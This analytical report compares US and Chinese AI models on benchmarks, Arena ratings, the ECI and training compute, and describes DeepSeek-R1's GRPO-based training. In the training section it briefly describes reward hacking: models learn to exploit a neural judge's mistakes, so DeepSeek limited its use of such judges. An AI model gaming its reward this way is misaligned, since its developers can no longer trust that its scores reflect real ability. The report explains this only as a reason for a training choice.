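Suppose that a US model scores 73% on a test and a Chinese one scores 50%. In the formula, a score is σ(x), where x is the model's advantage over the test's difficulty, multiplied by the test's slope. These two scores correspond to x = 1 and x = 0. Now let both models improve by the same amount, 2.94:

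| | US model | Chinese model | US lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | σ(1) = 73% | σ(0) = 50% | 23 points |
| After | σ(3.94) = 98% | σ(2.94) = 95% | 3 points |

The lead falls from 23 points to three, but the difference in x is still one, so the US model's odds of answering correctly remain 2.7 times the Chinese model's.

The same reasoning can test whether a ceiling explains Stanford HAI's figures. On MATH, the US lead at the end of 2023 was 24.3 points. A lead of that size requires the US model's odds to be at least 2.7 times as good, whatever the two scores were. If that ratio hadn't changed, the lead could have shrunk to 1.6 points a year later only if the US model had scored at least 99.0%. For the other tests, the calculation gives these thresholds:

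| Benchmark | US lead, end of 2023 | US lead, end of 2024 | US score needed for the ceiling to explain the whole fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 17.5 points | 0.3 points | At least 99.7% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 24.3 points | 1.6 points | At least 99.0% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 31.6 points | 3.7 points | At least 98.6% |
| MMMU (questions with images) | 13.5 points | 8.1 points | At least 85.5% |

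A score of 99.7% on MMLU would be hard to reach even for a model that could answer every valid question, because some of the questions are faulty. Stanford HAI cites a review that found 2% of the questions in MMLU's mathematics part invalid, one of the lowest rates among the nine tests it covered. The ceiling therefore made the narrowing look larger than it was but can't account for all of it. On MMLU at least, Chinese models made up real ground in 2024. The evidence is weakest for MMMU, where a much lower US score would have been enough to keep the gap from narrowing.

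This is consistent with the ECI, on which the US lead hardly changed in 2024. By the end of the year, that lead came almost entirely from o1, which was ahead mainly on problems harder than those in these four tests.

### The gap on Arena

Arena has no maximum score, so such a ceiling can't explain why the US lead shrank there. In May 2023, GPT-4 scored more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model less than 1,000, according to Fortune (2026). Under the Elo formula used in chess, a 300-point lead means that voters would prefer the better model about 85% of the time. In February 2025, the two countries were practically tied, with o1 at 1,405 and DeepSeek-R1 at 1,400.

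But the lead grew again, reaching 39 points by March 2026. The best US rating had risen by 98 points in 13 months and the best Chinese rating by 64. Stanford HAI nevertheless wrote in its 2026 report that the gap "has effectively closed". That fairly describes the change since 2023, but not the year before the report, when US models pulled further ahead.

The report is also inconsistent about what counts as a large gap. The best closed model led the best open-weight one by seven points in August 2024 and by 49 in March 2026, and Stanford HAI describes this gap as having "reopened". Yet it treats a 39-point lead as a gap that has effectively closed, although voters would hardly notice the difference between a 39-point lead and a 49-point one.

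Arena ratings can be converted into months in the same way as ECI scores. The highest US rating rose by about 7.5 points a month between February 2025 and March 2026. At that pace, a 39-point lead equals about five months, and the five-point lead in February 2025 equals less than one. Arena ratings are an imperfect measure of ability, but even the scores used to claim that the gap had closed imply a lag of several months.

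### Did China progress faster than the US?

To catch up, Chinese models had to improve faster than US models. The ECI uses one scale for the whole period, so it allows a direct comparison of their rates of improvement. The table shows the best model from each country on selected dates, using Epoch AI's later version of the scores.

| Date | Best Chinese model | Best US model | US lead |
|---|---|---|---|
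| December 31, 2023 | Yi-34B, 117.0 | GPT-4, 126.2 | 9.2 points |
| June 30, 2024 | Qwen2-72B, 125.3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 130.0 | 4.7 points |
| December 31, 2024 | DeepSeek-V3, 133.1 | o1, 142.7 | 9.6 points |
| January 20, 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, 139.7 | o1, 142.7 | 3.0 points |
| June 30, 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 (May version), 142.0 | o3-pro, 147.5 | 5.5 points |
| July 25, 2025 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking, 144.8 | o3-pro, 147.5 | 2.7 points |
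| December 31, 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2, 146.5 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 155.1 | 8.6 points |

Chinese models improved about as fast as US models in 2024 and 2025. The best Chinese score rose by 29.4 points over the two years and the best US score by 28.9, which is between 14 and 15 points a year for each. A straight line through each country's record-setting models from those years gives similar rates, about 15 points a year for China and 16 for the US.

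The gap was steady on average, but it narrowed and widened several times. Chinese models halved the US lead in the first half of 2024. They fell back in the autumn, when OpenAI released its reasoning models, and recovered most of the loss with R1. From then until July 2025, they roughly kept pace. They fell back again between August and December, when the US frontier rose by 7.6 points and the Chinese frontier by 1.7.

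Scores have error margins of a few points, so the difference between leads of 2.7 and 5.5 points could be due to chance. In July 2025, the 90% intervals of the best Chinese and US models overlapped, so the two may have been level. In December the intervals were more than 5 points apart, at 144.8 to 147.7 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 153.0 to 157.2 for GPT-5.2 Pro. The US lead at the end of 2025 was therefore real, and it had widened since July unless both July scores were far off.

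Whether Chinese models appear to be catching up depends on the start and end dates chosen. Between the end of 2023 and July 25, 2025, the best Chinese score rose by 27.7 points and the best US score by 21.3, making Chinese progress 30% faster. But in the 11 months from R1's release to the end of 2025, the best Chinese score rose by only 6.8 points, while the best US score rose by 12.4.

About half of China's gain in 2025 came on January 20, when R1 replaced DeepSeek-V3 as the best Chinese model. Chinese progress appears to match US progress if the period includes that day, but appears about half as fast if the period starts just after it. R1 was a real advance, but it came from applying a new kind of training to an existing model, and a developer can get the initial gain from that only once.

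Other sources also suggest that the narrowing stopped in early 2025. According to AISI, the gap between open and closed models shrank for a year and a half until January 2025, after which the trend depended on the test. On Arena, the US lead was five points in February 2025 and much larger a year later. These sources partly overlap, since DeepSeek-R1 was both the leading open model and the leading Chinese one, but they use different tests.

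CAISI uses trend lines to put the US lead at about eight months. A single figure for the whole period is consistent with the two countries improving at about the same pace, but the gap could also have slowly widened or narrowed. In cybersecurity, CAISI has drawn separate trend lines for US and Chinese models from early 2025 onward. Both rise, with the Chinese models still behind, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

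More Chinese companies came close to their country's frontier in 2025, as CAISI noted in its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking. Between September and December, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot all released models that scored from 143.8 to 146.5 on the ECI. None of these models came close to GPT-5, which had been out since August.

### Why the lag in months could fall while the gap in points stayed the same

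China's lag fell from 14 months in the spring of 2024 to about seven at the end of 2025, partly because the US frontier sped up. The lag could therefore shrink even if China only kept pace.

Epoch AI looked for a change of pace by fitting two connected straight lines to the frontier scores from December 2021 to December 2025. The lines fitted best when they met in April 2024, with the frontier rising by 8.3 points a year before then and 15.5 points a year afterward. Two lines fitted the data better than one, but the size of the acceleration is uncertain. The 90% interval for the later pace runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times the earlier one.

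A faster frontier makes the same score gap worth fewer months:

9 points ÷ 8.3 points a year ≈ 13 months

9 points ÷ 15.5 points a year ≈ 7 months

Chinese developers could therefore cut their lag from 13 months to seven without reducing the gap in capability. This was still an achievement, because they had to speed up almost as much as US developers did. If they had continued at 8.3 points a year while the US frontier rose by 15.5, the gap would have grown by about seven points a year.

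Whether Chinese models were catching up depends on the measure. Their lag in months was shorter in 2025 than in early 2024, but the gap in points was about as large at the end of 2025 as two years earlier. The lag is more useful for predicting how soon a capability will spread to Chinese models, while the gap in points is more useful for comparing the two countries' best models at a given time.

### Growth in training compute

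Training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model, is one possible explanation for the changing gap. Developers usually keep the figure secret, so researchers estimate it from a model's size and the amount of training data, or from the hardware. These are the estimates from Epoch AI for some of the largest models:

| Period | Chinese model | US model | US compute relative to Chinese |
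|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Qwen1.5-72B, 1.3 | GPT-4 (released in 2023), 21 | 16 times |
| Third quarter of 2024 | Qwen2.5-72B, 7.8 | Llama 3.1-405B, 38 | 5 times |
| Third quarter of 2025 | Qwen3-Max, 15 | Grok 4, 500 | 33 times |

*Compute in units of 10^24 calculations.*

The gap in compute between Chinese and US models narrowed in 2024 and widened in 2025. Compute for the largest of these Chinese models grew more than elevenfold between early 2024 and September 2025, or about 4.5 times a year, but most of that growth came in 2024. In the year from Qwen2.5-72B to Qwen3-Max, compute only doubled, while between the US models Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 4 it increased 13-fold.

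The last ratio in the table overstates the US advantage. xAI used far more compute than most of its rivals, and Epoch AI marks its estimates for Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max as speculative. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, also speculative, is 66 in the same units, only about four times the figure for Qwen3-Max. GPT-5 also has a higher ECI than Grok 4, though it was trained with perhaps an eighth of the compute.

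DeepSeek's models are stronger evidence that compute alone did not determine the pace. Epoch AI estimates that training took 3.4 × 10^24 calculations for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and about 4.2 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-V3.2 11 months later. Training compute rose by only about a quarter, yet the ECI score rose from 133.1 to 146.5, slightly more than the US frontier gained in all of 2025.

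## Did DeepSeek-R1 match OpenAI's o1?

Test results suggest that DeepSeek-R1 matched o1 in mathematics and contest programming. R1 was weaker on graduate-level science questions and much weaker at recalling facts, and it scored about three points lower on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI had already announced o1's successor, o3, a month before R1 came out.

### From o1-preview to R1

When OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini in September 2024, it also published results for the full o1, which the public could not yet use. It did not publish the training method, and it hid most of the models' reasoning from users. Competitors knew reinforcement learning had produced the gains, but they had to work out the details themselves.

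Chinese companies released their first competing reasoning models about ten weeks after o1-preview. DeepSeek put R1-Lite-Preview on its chat site on November 20, without releasing the weights, and Alibaba posted the weights of QwQ-32B-Preview about a week later. QwQ came close to OpenAI's first reasoning models but did not clearly catch up with them. In DeepSeek's later tests, QwQ solved 50.0% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, while o1-mini, which OpenAI had released the same day as o1-preview, solved 63.6%. OpenAI had reported 44.6% for o1-preview. QwQ also trailed o1-mini on GPQA Diamond, by 54.5% to 60.0%, and on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, by 41.9% to 53.8%.

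OpenAI then moved ahead again. It released the full o1 in ChatGPT on December 5, 2024, gave developers an updated version, o1-1217, on December 17, and announced o3 on December 20. On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1 and Moonshot introduced Kimi k1.5. R1 drew far more attention than k1.5, partly because of its open weights and low reported cost.

The two Chinese companies compared their models with different sets of o1 scores. *Kimi k1.5* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used the scores from September 2024, while DeepSeek used the higher scores for o1-1217.

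| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| o1, September 2024 scores | 74.4% | 94.8% |
| Kimi k1.5 | 77.5% | 96.2% |
| o1-1217 | 79.2% | 96.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% |

Kimi k1.5 scored higher than the September version of o1 on both tests and slightly lower than o1-1217 on both. The choice of version also affects how Kimi k1.5 compares on Codeforces, a site for programming contests. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives o1's September rating as 1,673, while o1-1217's rating is 2,061. DeepSeek had the stronger claim to parity because it compared its model with o1-1217, the higher-scoring version.

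### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek described its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Nature published a peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, in September 2025.

The company began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a version of V3 that had been trained only to predict text. Developers usually train such a model on worked solutions before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped that step for its first reasoning model, R1-Zero, because it suspected that human solutions would make the model less likely to find better methods. It instructed the model only to write its reasoning and then its answer, each between a pair of markers.

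Simple rules determined the rewards. For a mathematics problem, a program compared the model's final answer with the known one. For a programming problem, it ran the model's code on test cases. The model also earned a reward for using the required format. No reward depended on the quality of the reasoning.

DeepSeek did not use another neural network to judge the answers because it had found that models learn to exploit such a judge's mistakes during long training, a problem known as reward hacking. It had also tried rewarding individual steps of a solution and having the model search through many possible steps, as chess programs do, but neither worked well enough at scale. Moonshot also did without these two techniques in Kimi k1.5.

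Rule-based rewards require questions whose answers a program can check. DeepSeek's training set included 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically. R1 was therefore trained on the same kinds of question as those in the AIME, Codeforces and GPQA Diamond, the tests on which the claim that it matched o1 mainly rests.

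### The GRPO algorithm

DeepSeek used an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of answers, 16 in R1-Zero's case, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the rest of the group:

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here, r is the reward for one answer and A is its advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

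If four of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the rewards have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Each right answer then has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. If all 16 answers also get the format reward, the advantages stay the same, because the mean rises by the same amount as each reward.

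| Right answers out of 16 | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 12 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |

A rare success on a hard question has a large effect, as does a rare mistake on an easy one. If the answers are all right or all wrong, they get equal rewards, and the model learns nothing from the question about which answers are better.

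The advantage then enters the quantity that training tries to maximize, which for one answer is:

min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − β × D

The ratio ρ (rho) is the answer's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The clip function keeps this ratio within a range set by ε (epsilon), so that no single answer changes the model too much. D measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy, and β (beta) sets the size of the penalty for moving. DeepSeek set β to a small value, 0.001, and replaced the reference copy every 400 steps, so the model could change a lot over the whole run.

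An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to predict the rewards. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves memory and computing. In DeepSeek's test on a small model, PPO with its usual settings did considerably worse than GRPO, but after careful tuning it did nearly as well. GRPO's main advantage was therefore that it needed fewer resources and was easier to use.

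During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers became much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although DeepSeek had not trained it on examples of this.

Much of R1's success came from the quality of V3, because the method needed a strong model to start from. DeepSeek first tried it on two smaller models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but their answers tended to become repetitive as they grew longer, and their AIME scores showed no meaningful improvement. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 47.0% on the AIME after large-scale reinforcement learning, about the same as QwQ. V3-Base has 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion at a time.

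V3-Base might also have picked up some reasoning from OpenAI's models, because its training data included web pages containing answers those models had generated. DeepSeek says it did not add such answers on purpose. To check whether its method depended on them, DeepSeek applied it to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from August 2024 that predates o1. The trained model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's fine-tuned version. The method can therefore teach reasoning without examples from o1, but this experiment can't show how much OpenAI's answers helped V3-Base.

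### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was good at reasoning but awkward to use. It mixed English and Chinese in its working, and it was poor at ordinary requests such as writing. To fix this, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and trained R1 in four stages:

1. It fine-tuned the model on several thousand readable solutions. Most started as correct answers from R1-Zero, which people and other models then rewrote.
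2. It used GRPO on reasoning problems again, with an added reward for keeping to one language.
3. It had the resulting model write many solutions, kept the good ones and added examples of writing and other general tasks. It then fine-tuned on the combined set, which had about 800,000 examples, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that later versions extended to cover R1.
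4. It ran a final round of reinforcement learning on both reasoning and general requests. Because no rule can check whether a piece of writing is good, neural networks judged the general answers. DeepSeek used these judges only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, to limit reward hacking.

Guo and colleagues tested the model after each stage. AlpacaEval 2.0, in the last column, uses a language model to judge answers to everyday requests.

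| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 75.8% | 24.7% |
| R1 after stage 1 | 59.0% | 66.1% | 50.1% |
| R1 after stage 2 | 74.0% | 70.7% | 55.8% |
| R1 after stage 3 | 78.1% | 71.2% | 62.1% |
| R1 after stage 4 | 79.8% | 71.5% | 87.6% |

R1-Zero was already almost as good at the AIME as the finished R1. The four training stages mostly made the model more pleasant to use, but it became somewhat worse at science. R1-Zero scored 75.8% on GPQA Diamond, level with o1's 75.7%, while R1 scored four points lower.

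### The scores DeepSeek reported

These are the results that *DeepSeek-R1* gives for five of the best-known tests:

| Test | Answers per question for R1 | R1 | o1-1217 | R1's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 64 | 79.8% | 79.2% | +0.6 |
| MATH-500 | 16 | 97.3% | 96.4% | +0.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 64 | 71.5% | 75.7% | −4.2 |
| Codeforces rating | 16 | 2,029 | 2,061 | −32 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Not given | 49.2% | 48.9% | +0.3 |

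R1's percentages on the AIME, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond are averages over all its answers, so a problem it solved in 48 of 64 attempts counts as 75% solved. DeepSeek set the sampling temperature, which controls how much the answers vary, to 0.6. It found that always choosing the most likely next word made the model repeat itself and made its scores less stable. DeepSeek copied o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because o1 was hard to access from mainland China, so each company tested its own model, possibly with different settings.

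DeepSeek gives scores for R1 and o1 on ten tests, and each model was ahead on five. But R1's biggest lead was 2.5 points, on LiveCodeBench, while o1 had much larger leads on some of the others. o1 scored 61.7% against R1's 53.3% on Aider-Polyglot, a test of editing code in several languages, and 47.0% against 30.1% on SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts.

### Which differences exceed the noise?

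R1's lead over o1 on the 2024 AIME equals less than a fifth of one problem. The competition has two 15-problem papers a year, so each of the 30 problems is worth 3.3 percentage points.

Luck affects such a score in two ways. First, the model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. With one attempt per problem, a model that averages 80% could easily score seven points higher or lower. Averaging 64 attempts per problem reduces this error to less than one point. Second, the score depends on which 30 problems were on the exam, and more attempts can't correct for that. R1 failed all 64 attempts at three of the problems, and an exam with one more or one fewer such problem would have changed its score by about three points.

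A rough margin of error for the second kind of luck comes from treating each test as a random sample of possible questions:

| Test | Questions | Difference between R1 and o1 | 95% margin for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 0.6 points | ±20 points |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 0.9 points | ±2 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 4.2 points | ±9 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 0.3 points | ±6 points |

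These margins are too wide because they were calculated as if the models had answered different questions. Both models answered the same questions and probably found many of the same ones hard, which makes the comparison more precise. Even so, R1's leads on the AIME, MATH-500 and SWE-bench Verified are too small to show that it was better. The Codeforces difference is also small. By the usual chess formula, a player rated 32 points higher would win about 55% of the time, and DeepSeek based R1's rating on only ten contests.

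The result on GPQA Diamond is less clear. DeepSeek marks o1's lead as statistically significant. If OpenAI also averaged many attempts, o1 was almost certainly better on these 198 questions. It would probably also be better on a new set of science questions, though that is less certain. On SimpleQA, which has more than 4,000 questions, o1's 17-point lead is too large to be luck.

Small differences on small tests do not prove that two models are equal, because on 30 problems a true difference of five or even ten points could easily go unnoticed. DeepSeek had also used the AIME as its main test during early development, so it may have chosen methods that happened to suit that exam.

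DeepSeek later tested R1 on newer math competitions. On one of the two 2025 AIME papers, R1 averaged 11.3 problems out of 15 and o1 averaged 12.0. On the 2024 AMC 12, an easier exam in the same series, R1 scored 143.7 points out of 150 and o1 scored 141.0. Neither difference is large enough to show which model is better, but R1's good results on newer exams make it unlikely that its earlier AIME score was a fluke.

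### Independent tests of R1

CAISI ran R1 on several of the same or similar tests, though it did not test o1:

| Test | DeepSeek's result for R1 | CAISI's result for R1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 71.5% | 72.6% |
| Competition mathematics | 79.8% (AIME 2024) | 58.3% (OTIS-AIME 2025) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 49.2% | 25.4% |

The GPQA results agree closely, which supports both R1's score and the finding that it trailed o1. The mathematics results come from different exams. OTIS-AIME is a practice version of the AIME with its own problems, so R1's lower score on it doesn't contradict DeepSeek's result if those problems are harder. CAISI's result doesn't show which model was better at mathematics, because there is no score for o1 on the same exam.

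The software result is more damaging. DeepSeek used a system called Agentless, which leads the model through fixed steps to find and repair a fault. CAISI tested the models as agents, which must choose their own steps and use software tools. R1 was badly suited to this because, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge, it could not use tools and had received little reinforcement learning on software engineering. R1 therefore matched o1 on SWE-bench Verified only in DeepSeek's setup, and may not match it on work in which the model has to act on its own.

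NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, provides little evidence on whether R1 had matched o1 in January, because the US models it tested were GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4, all released at least four months after R1. The comparison is relevant to which country led in the summer of 2025, and the report quotes the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind".

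On January 24, 2025, R1 tied for first place on Arena with o1 and an experimental Gemini model in the ranking that adjusts for the length and formatting of answers. Arena gives models the same rank when the votes don't show a clear difference, and R1 had been out for only four days, so it may have had too few votes to show one. But R1 trailed o1 by only five points in February, which suggests that the two models really were close on Arena. However, the last stage of R1's training aimed to produce answers people like, which is also what Arena measures.

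### Were they equal in general ability?

The ECI is the best available evidence. In the later version of the scores, R1 was about four points above o1-preview and three below o1. Epoch AI gives 90% intervals of 137.3 to 140.8 for R1 and 140.9 to 143.7 for o1. These don't quite overlap, so o1 was probably more capable overall.

A gap of three points is compatible with nearly equal scores in mathematics. The ECI formula predicts how o1 should score on a test when R1's score is known. The prediction depends on the test's slope, and the table uses the two slopes that Epoch AI gives as examples, 0.08 and 0.21:

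| R1's score | o1's expected score, shallow slope | o1's expected score, steep slope |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 56% | 65% |
| 80% | 84% | 88% |
| 97% | 98% | 98% |

On MATH-500, where R1 scored 97%, the expected difference is only about one point. On the AIME, it is 1 to 2.5 problems out of 30, which chance could easily hide. The two best-known results supporting parity therefore came from tests that were unlikely to reveal a gap of this size.

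R1 also lacked some abilities that these scores do not measure. For example, the full o1 could work with images, while R1 could read only text.

R1 did not quite match o1, but o1 was the only model on Epoch AI's list with a higher score on the day R1 was released. Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI had nothing as strong. The first model from a US company other than OpenAI to score higher was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released five weeks later, on February 24.

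### Were they level in time?

R1 came out a little over four months after o1-preview, six and a half weeks after the full o1 and five weeks after o1-1217. Each interval measures DeepSeek's lag only if R1 was as good as that model. R1 was clearly better than o1-preview, so DeepSeek took at most a little over four months to reach that level.

The five-week figure applies to the tests on which R1 equaled o1-1217. DeepSeek's updated R1, released on May 28, 2025, was the first Chinese model to come within a point of o1 on the ECI. It came out more than five months after o1-1217, a gap much closer to China's average lag of seven months.

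Since the frontier includes only released models, o1 was the right model to compare with R1 until o3 came out in April 2025. But OpenAI already had test results for o3 in December 2024, and DeepSeek can't have held R1 back for nearly as long. It built R1 on V3, which Amodei said was trained in November and December 2024. The reinforcement learning took only about eight days for R1-Zero and another three or four for R1.

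The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April has an ECI of 147.1, 7.3 points above R1, or about six months of progress at the frontier's usual pace. The December version may have been somewhat different, but if it was about as capable, the gap between the two companies' best finished models in January 2025 was more than twice the gap between R1 and o1.

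## On which kinds of task did later Chinese reasoning models match US ones?

The Chinese reasoning models that followed R1 in 2025 came close to the best US models in contest mathematics and on science exams. They did worse on agentic tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity.

These are the main models on both sides, with scores from the earlier version of Epoch AI's table:

| Model | Country | Released in 2025 | ECI |
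|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | US | April 16 | 146.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | US | May 22 | 143.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 (the updated R1) | China | May 28 | 141.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | China | July 25 | 145.3 |
| GPT-5 | US | August 7 | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | China | August 21 | 138.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | November 6 | 145.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | China | December 1 | 144.6 |

Qwen3-235B-Thinking has the best claim to have matched o3 overall, since it scored only 1.5 points lower, well within the margin of error. But OpenAI released GPT-5 just 13 days after Qwen3-235B-Thinking, and none of the five Chinese models reached GPT-5's level, even at the top of their 90% intervals.

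### CAISI's two evaluations

An overall score can hide large differences between kinds of task, and the best evidence on those differences comes from two CAISI evaluations. The first, which NIST published in September 2025, compared R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance. Some benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others privately with academic institutions and federal agencies. The second, from December, added Kimi K2 Thinking and referred readers to the first report for its methods.

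CAISI ran the models itself instead of relying on the developers' own scores. It is not a disinterested party, since President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models. Yet its scores are kinder to DeepSeek than the commerce secretary's verdict was. These are the results that CAISI published with the second evaluation, in percent:

| Test | What it tests | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | K2 Thinking | V3.1 | R1-0528 |
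|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 | Contest mathematics | 91.8 | 82.2 | 93.1 | 86.2 | 87.6 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Contest mathematics | 91.9 | 66.7 | 84.3 | 77.6 | 73.3 |
| GPQA | Science questions | 86.9 | 78.8 | 83.8 | 79.3 | 81.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 89.8 | 90.2 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| MMMLU | Knowledge in many languages | 87.7 | 83.8 | 83.2 | 82.2 | 81.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repairs | 63.0 | 66.7 | 56.2 | 54.8 | 44.6 |
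| CVE-Bench | Cybersecurity | 65.6 | 66.7 | 50.5 | 36.7 | 36.0 |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity | 73.5 | 46.9 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 35.5 |

### Contest mathematics and exam questions

Kimi K2 Thinking, released three months after GPT-5, was about level with it in contest mathematics. It led by 1.3 points on SMT 2025 and trailed by 7.6 points, or only about two problems, on OTIS-AIME. The two DeepSeek models trailed GPT-5 by 14 to 19 points on OTIS-AIME.

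DeepSeek then caught up on this kind of problem too, at least by its own figures. Kellogg (2025), in *DeepSeek 3.2*, describes a company chart that puts V3.2 at about 93.1% on the 2025 AIME and GPT-5 at about 94.6%. V3.2-Speciale, a variant that uses more computation and could not use tools at launch, scored about 96.0%. The three scores differ by less than one problem out of 30. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the company's report, describes V3.2 as comparable to GPT-5 on reasoning benchmarks. If so, DeepSeek was less than four months behind on these tests. However, GPT-5 was so close to a perfect score that the AIME could not have revealed much of an advantage.

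On GPQA, Kimi K2 Thinking trailed GPT-5 by 3.1 points, or about six of the 198 questions. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the gap was only half a point. But near-equal scores on MMLU-Pro are poor evidence of equal ability, because the original R1 scored 87.5% in the same evaluation, just 2.3 points below GPT-5, although it was far behind GPT-5 on most of the other tests.

### Software engineering and cybersecurity

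The gaps were wider on the three agentic tests. Kimi K2 Thinking trailed Opus 4 by 10.5 points on SWE-bench Verified and 16.2 points on CVE-Bench, and it trailed GPT-5 by 33.5 points on Cybench. DeepSeek-V3.1, which came out two weeks after GPT-5, did no better on any of the three.

According to NIST's summary of the first evaluation, the best US model solved over 20% more software and cybersecurity tasks than the best DeepSeek model, V3.1. The gap varied widely between tests. On SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4 led V3.1 by 12 points, which means it solved 22% more tasks. On each of the two cybersecurity tests, the best US model solved over 80% more tasks than V3.1.

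Some of the contrast between exams and agentic tests comes from another ceiling effect, because GPT-5 scored about 92% on the mathematics contests, which left little room for a higher score. The next table reduces this problem by comparing the odds of success. A figure of 2 means the US model's odds were twice those of Kimi K2 Thinking, and a figure below 1 means Kimi K2 Thinking was ahead.

| Test | GPT-5's odds relative to K2 Thinking's | Opus 4's odds relative to K2 Thinking's |
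|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| GPQA | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| MMMLU | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| CVE-Bench | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Cybench | 4.2 | 1.3 |

By this measure, GPT-5 was no further ahead on software repairs than on science questions, and its lead was slightly smaller on CVE-Bench than on OTIS-AIME. Only Cybench stands out. The comparison with GPT-5 therefore does not fit well with a simple division in which the Chinese model was level on exams and behind on agentic work.

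The comparison with Opus 4 fits a split between mathematics and agentic tasks much better. Kimi K2 Thinking had almost three times Opus 4's odds of success on both mathematics tests but lower odds on all three agentic ones. A ceiling on test scores can't explain this reversal, because it could only narrow the gap between the two models.

R1-0528 is an even better match for Opus 4, since the two came out six days apart and were about equally capable overall, with overlapping ECI intervals. R1-0528 scored 5.4 and 6.6 points higher on the mathematics tests and 2.5 points higher on GPQA, but 22 points lower on SWE-bench Verified and 31 points lower on CVE-Bench.

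Claude models, however, tend to be stronger at agentic tasks than at mathematics, so a comparison with Opus 4 partly reflects Anthropic's priorities. OpenAI's gpt-oss, which came out 16 days before V3.1 and has a similar ECI, is a useful second comparison. V3.1 beat it by 12 points on SWE-bench Verified, and also in mathematics and science, but trailed it by 5.5 points on CVE-Bench and 9.5 on Cybench. Compared with gpt-oss, then, DeepSeek was still weaker in cybersecurity but not in software.

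Chinese models also improved quickly at repairing software. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 25.4% for R1 in January to 44.6% for R1-0528 in May and 54.8% for V3.1 in August. Kimi K2 Thinking improved little on V3.1's score, but it raised the best Chinese score on CVE-Bench by almost 14 points.

### Was Kimi K2 Thinking a leading agent?

Other sources rated Kimi K2 Thinking more highly. DeepLearning.AI's *Top Agentic Results, Open Weights* describes it as a challenger to the top closed models on agentic tasks that can make hundreds of tool calls in a row and reason between them. Pandaily's *Kimi K2 Thinking Ranks No. 2 Globally, No. 1 Among Open-Source Models* (2025) reports that Artificial Analysis ranked it just behind GPT-5 overall.

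These assessments may be consistent with CAISI's. CAISI's agentic tests covered only software and cybersecurity, and the model may have been better at other tasks that use tools. A high overall rank can also come from mathematics and science, where CAISI found the model strong.

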